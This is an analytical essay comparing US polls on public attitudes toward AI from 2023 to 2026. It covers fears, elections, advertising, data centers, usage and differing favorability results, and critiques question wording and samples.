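| Position, July 19–20, 2023 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others | Tried | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technology "can be dangerous", not "fears are overblown" | 74% | 70% | 76% | 76% | 65% | 77% |
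| Real fear: AI could "spread misinformation" | 79% | 75% | 81% | 82% | 70% | 82% |
| Real fear: AI could "create massive fraud" | 75% | 70% | 77% | 79% | 67% | 78% |
| Real fear: AI could "cause machines to turn on humans" | 48% | 43% | 48% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Real fear: AI could "cause nuclear war" | 45% | 45% | 46% | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| "Fearful", not "optimistic", about recent advances | 54% | 49% | 59% | 54% | 40% | 59% |
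| Presidential candidates are already using AI in their campaigns | 69% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| Presidential campaigns should have to disclose how they use AI | 81% | 81% | 80% | 81% | 74% | 83% |
| AI will make marketing and ads worse, not more relevant | 51% | 43% | 58% | 53% | 31% | 59% |
| AI will destroy creativity in marketing, not spur it | 57% | 52% | 62% | 57% | 44% | 62% |

### Misinformation and elections

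In the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2023), more voters called misinformation a real fear than any other danger on the list. The wording made it easy to agree, because the statement was "It could spread misinformation" and it is hard to deny that AI could spread some.

In October 2023, the University of Chicago and AP-NORC asked the more demanding question of whether AI would increase misinformation in the 2024 election. They found that 58% of adults expected an increase, 6% a decrease and 34% not much difference. Someone who expected widespread misinformation with or without AI could choose "not much difference" and still agree that AI could spread misinformation, so the 58% is a better estimate of how many people thought AI would make the problem worse. According to AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), only 14% were even somewhat likely to use AI for information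 about the election.

The shares of Democrats and Republicans who wanted campaigns to disclose their use of AI were within a percentage point of each other. The question covered drafting fundraising emails with a chatbot as well as faking a video of an opponent, so it does not show what voters thought of deepfakes specifically. The University of Maryland's question about banning deepfakes in campaign ads is better evidence of that.

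In August 2026, 55% of voters thought foreign powers were manipulating social media to affect US elections. This is not a finding about AI, although the release puts it under a heading that mentions "AI concerns". Foreign governments ran such campaigns with human writers long before ChatGPT.

### General danger and human survival

A voter could reasonably have agreed with both answers to the general question in July 2023, since a technology can be dangerous even if fears about it are exaggerated. The 74% who chose "can be dangerous" may therefore include some people who were not very worried.

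Among voters who had heard of OpenAI and ChatGPT, 79% said AI can be dangerous, compared with 63% of those who had not, but voters who had tried AI were 12 points less likely to say so than those who had not. The most worried group must have been the voters who had heard of ChatGPT but never used an AI tool. If everyone who had tried AI had also heard of ChatGPT, this group was 36% of the sample, and about nine in ten of them thought AI can be dangerous. They presumably knew AI mainly from the news, where warnings were common that year.

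The poll has published no question on whether AI could threaten human survival. The closest are the July 2023 questions on machines turning on humans and on nuclear war, but neither event would necessarily end humanity. Voters who had not heard of ChatGPT split 50–50 on both questions. Many of them may have been guessing, as voters seem to have done on the same survey's question about IRS whistleblowers they had never heard of.

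In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The total is 25 points above the 48% in Harvard's 2023 question about machines turning on humans, but the questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much fear has grown. A person who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" about it, but might have called the fear overblown in 2023. Fear may well have grown too, since the Quinnipiac survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

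Even so, 52% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Harvard results from 2023 were similar, with fraud and misinformation a much more common concern than hostile machines.

### Advertising

MediaPost's summary of a survey on AI in marketing does not give the survey's date, but its four percentages all match those from the July 2023 wave. In that wave, 58% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats expected AI to make ads worse. Among people who had tried AI, 69% expected more relevant ads, while 59% of those who had not tried it expected worse ones. The article also refers to the launch of ChatGPT "last year", which places it in 2023.

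The pollsters asked about AI "in campaigns and business", so some voters may have had political ads in mind. The two answers can also both be true, since an ad can be more relevant because a company has collected more data on the viewer, and the viewer may consider that worse. Stagwell, which owns the poll, sells marketing and so has an interest in the subject, but the results did little to promote its use of AI. Voters split almost evenly on relevance, and most expected AI to destroy creativity.

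MediaPost took the optimism of people who had tried AI as a sign that familiarity makes the technology less worrying. As with the answers on jobs, it is at least as likely that enthusiasts tried it first. Familiarity also doesn't explain much of the party gap. Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to have tried AI, and people who had tried it were 28 points less likely to expect worse ads. Multiplying the two figures gives about three points of the 15-point party gap.

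The parties have since reversed positions on AI in advertising, as they have on jobs. Gallup later found that 59% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans viewed businesses' use of AI in advertising negatively. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Gallup also found that adults under 30 were the most negative age group, at 66%, although young people are usually among the heaviest users of new technology.

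### Dangers and data centers in 2026

In July 2026, 82% of voters said AI has social dangers. They named job loss (41%) and power use (30%) as the main ones, according to the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll release. The release gives no figure for misinformation, the most common fear in 2023, but that doesn't mean people stopped worrying about it. In 2023 voters judged each danger separately and could call all of them real, while in 2026 they apparently had to pick the most important. The 2023 list left out power use, so the poll cannot show how much that concern has grown.

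Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, have made AI's electricity use a local issue. In July, the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll found that 62% of voters thought data centers consume too much power and water and give too little back to the places around them. That statement combines three complaints, and a voter might agree with only one. Asked about a data center in their own neighborhood, 53% of voters opposed it and 25% supported it. The same share, 53%, said one should not be allowed near them even if the company provided local jobs, benefits and protections. This suggests that such promises would win over few opponents.

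In September, 53% of voters opposed banning data center construction in their state. This is compatible with the 53% who opposed local construction two months earlier, because the two results concern different places and different actions. A voter might object to the noise and power lines from a data center at the end of her street but not to the same building in an industrial area 100 miles away, so she would oppose both the local project and a statewide ban. She might also want her town to decide each case, which a state ban would prevent. If both majorities held in a single month, at least 6% of voters would have to take both positions, because the two shares add up to 106%, and the true overlap could be much larger.

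When voters had only two answers to choose from, 47% favored a ban, which is a lot of support for such a drastic measure. The September result therefore does not show enthusiasm for data centers.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which has a stronger sample because it recruits its panel at random, also found opposition to local projects. In February and March, 49% of respondents opposed new data centers in their area, 21% were in favor and 30% were neither. Democrats were opposed by 57% to 17% and Republicans by a narrower 38% to 28%. Overall opposition was slightly lower than in the Harvard poll, perhaps because "area" is vaguer than "neighborhood" and probably sounds less close to home. Annenberg reported that local opposition had risen sharply by June and July.

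### Use and the overall effect on society

Voters' own use of AI has clearly increased since 2023. In July 2023, 28% had tried an AI tool. In July 2026, 57% said they personally used AI, and 58% said so in September. The comparison with 2023 probably understates the growth, because the 2023 figure includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, and such people would probably not say they "use" AI. The one-point rise between July and September 2026 is well within sampling error.

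The online sample does not seem to have inflated the 2023 figure much. Three months later, 30% of adults in AP-NORC's randomly recruited panel had used an AI chatbot or image generator.

In July 2026, 56% of AI users said they used it daily, which is about 32% of all voters. In September, 58% of users said so, or about 34% of voters. The September release, published on the HarrisX site, also puts daily use at 60% for Republicans, 56% for Democrats and 46% for independents. Those figures average about 55%, not 58%, with any realistic mix of the parties, so at least one number in the release is probably wrong.

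Voters' overall judgments depended heavily on the question. In July, they split 50–50 on whether AI is amazing and 60% called it a huge advancement, but 57% chose the answer that AI would degrade society and create mass unemployment. In September, 49% considered it one of the greatest innovations of our time and 55% said it mostly helps society today.

Both majorities could be real even if opinion did not improve over the summer. The September question was about AI's effect today, and the July question was about what AI is likely to do. A voter who uses a chatbot for recipes but expects AI to take her son's job in five years could say that AI helps society now and will degrade it later. The 82% who saw social dangers are also compatible with the 55% who saw mostly help, because people can consider a technology both dangerous and mostly helpful, as most would say of cars.

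In September, 53% of Harvard CAPS/Harris respondents saw recent calls by major AI companies to slow down development as a sign that the companies were willing to cooperate with the federal government on regulation. That share is higher than one might expect, since 74% of adults told Quinnipiac the same month that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why one poll found 56% favorable and another 26%

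Two surveys of registered voters in 2026 found very different views of AI. NBC News interviewed 1,000 voters by phone and online from February 27 to March 3, and 26% had a favorable view, according to The Washington Times (2026). HarrisX interviewed 2,011 in July, and 56% had a favorable view, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* in the *New York Post* (Barrab, 2026). The table lists these results with other overall judgments of AI from 2026. The last column gives the percentage not accounted for by the published answers.

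| Survey | Question | Positive | Negative | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | View of AI | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| NBC News, February–March | Benefits or risks greater | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| HarrisX, July | View of AI | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | 53% | 13% |

The answer options probably explain part of the 30-point gap. NBC's results leave room for 28% of voters with no clear view, and HarrisX's for only 8%, so HarrisX probably offered no neutral answer or made it less prominent. Even if another 20% of NBC's voters had taken a side and all chosen "favorable", its figure would have been 46%, still ten points short of HarrisX's. They would not all have chosen it. When NBC asked about benefits and risks, which left only 9% undecided, the negative side gained more than the positive side.

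The surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. NBC had voters rate AI in a list with President Trump, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Kamala Harris and Iran, which may have led them to see AI as another political controversy. HarrisX asked whether AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 72% agreed. If that question came first, it reminded voters of a benefit just before they gave their overall view.

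NBC's list also led to a misleading comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans like AI less than ICE, based on negative views exceeding positive ones by 20 points for AI and 18 for ICE. A two-point difference is not meaningful in a sample of 1,000, and more voters had a negative view of ICE (56%) than of AI (46%).

A real change in opinion between March and July is an unlikely explanation. Quinnipiac's question on good and harm in daily life got nearly the same result in September as in March, and expectations about jobs had been getting worse.

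The remaining possible explanation is the samples, since HarrisX's online panels may lean toward people who are comfortable with technology. The Harvard poll, which HarrisX helps conduct, also found in September that a majority, 55%, said AI mostly helps society. But the panels cannot be consistently far more favorable to AI, because the Harvard results on slowing its development were close to AP-NORC's. To separate the effects of sample and wording, HarrisX would have to ask its panel the NBC question, with the same list and the same neutral option. Until then, neither 56% nor 26% reliably measures how many voters like AI.
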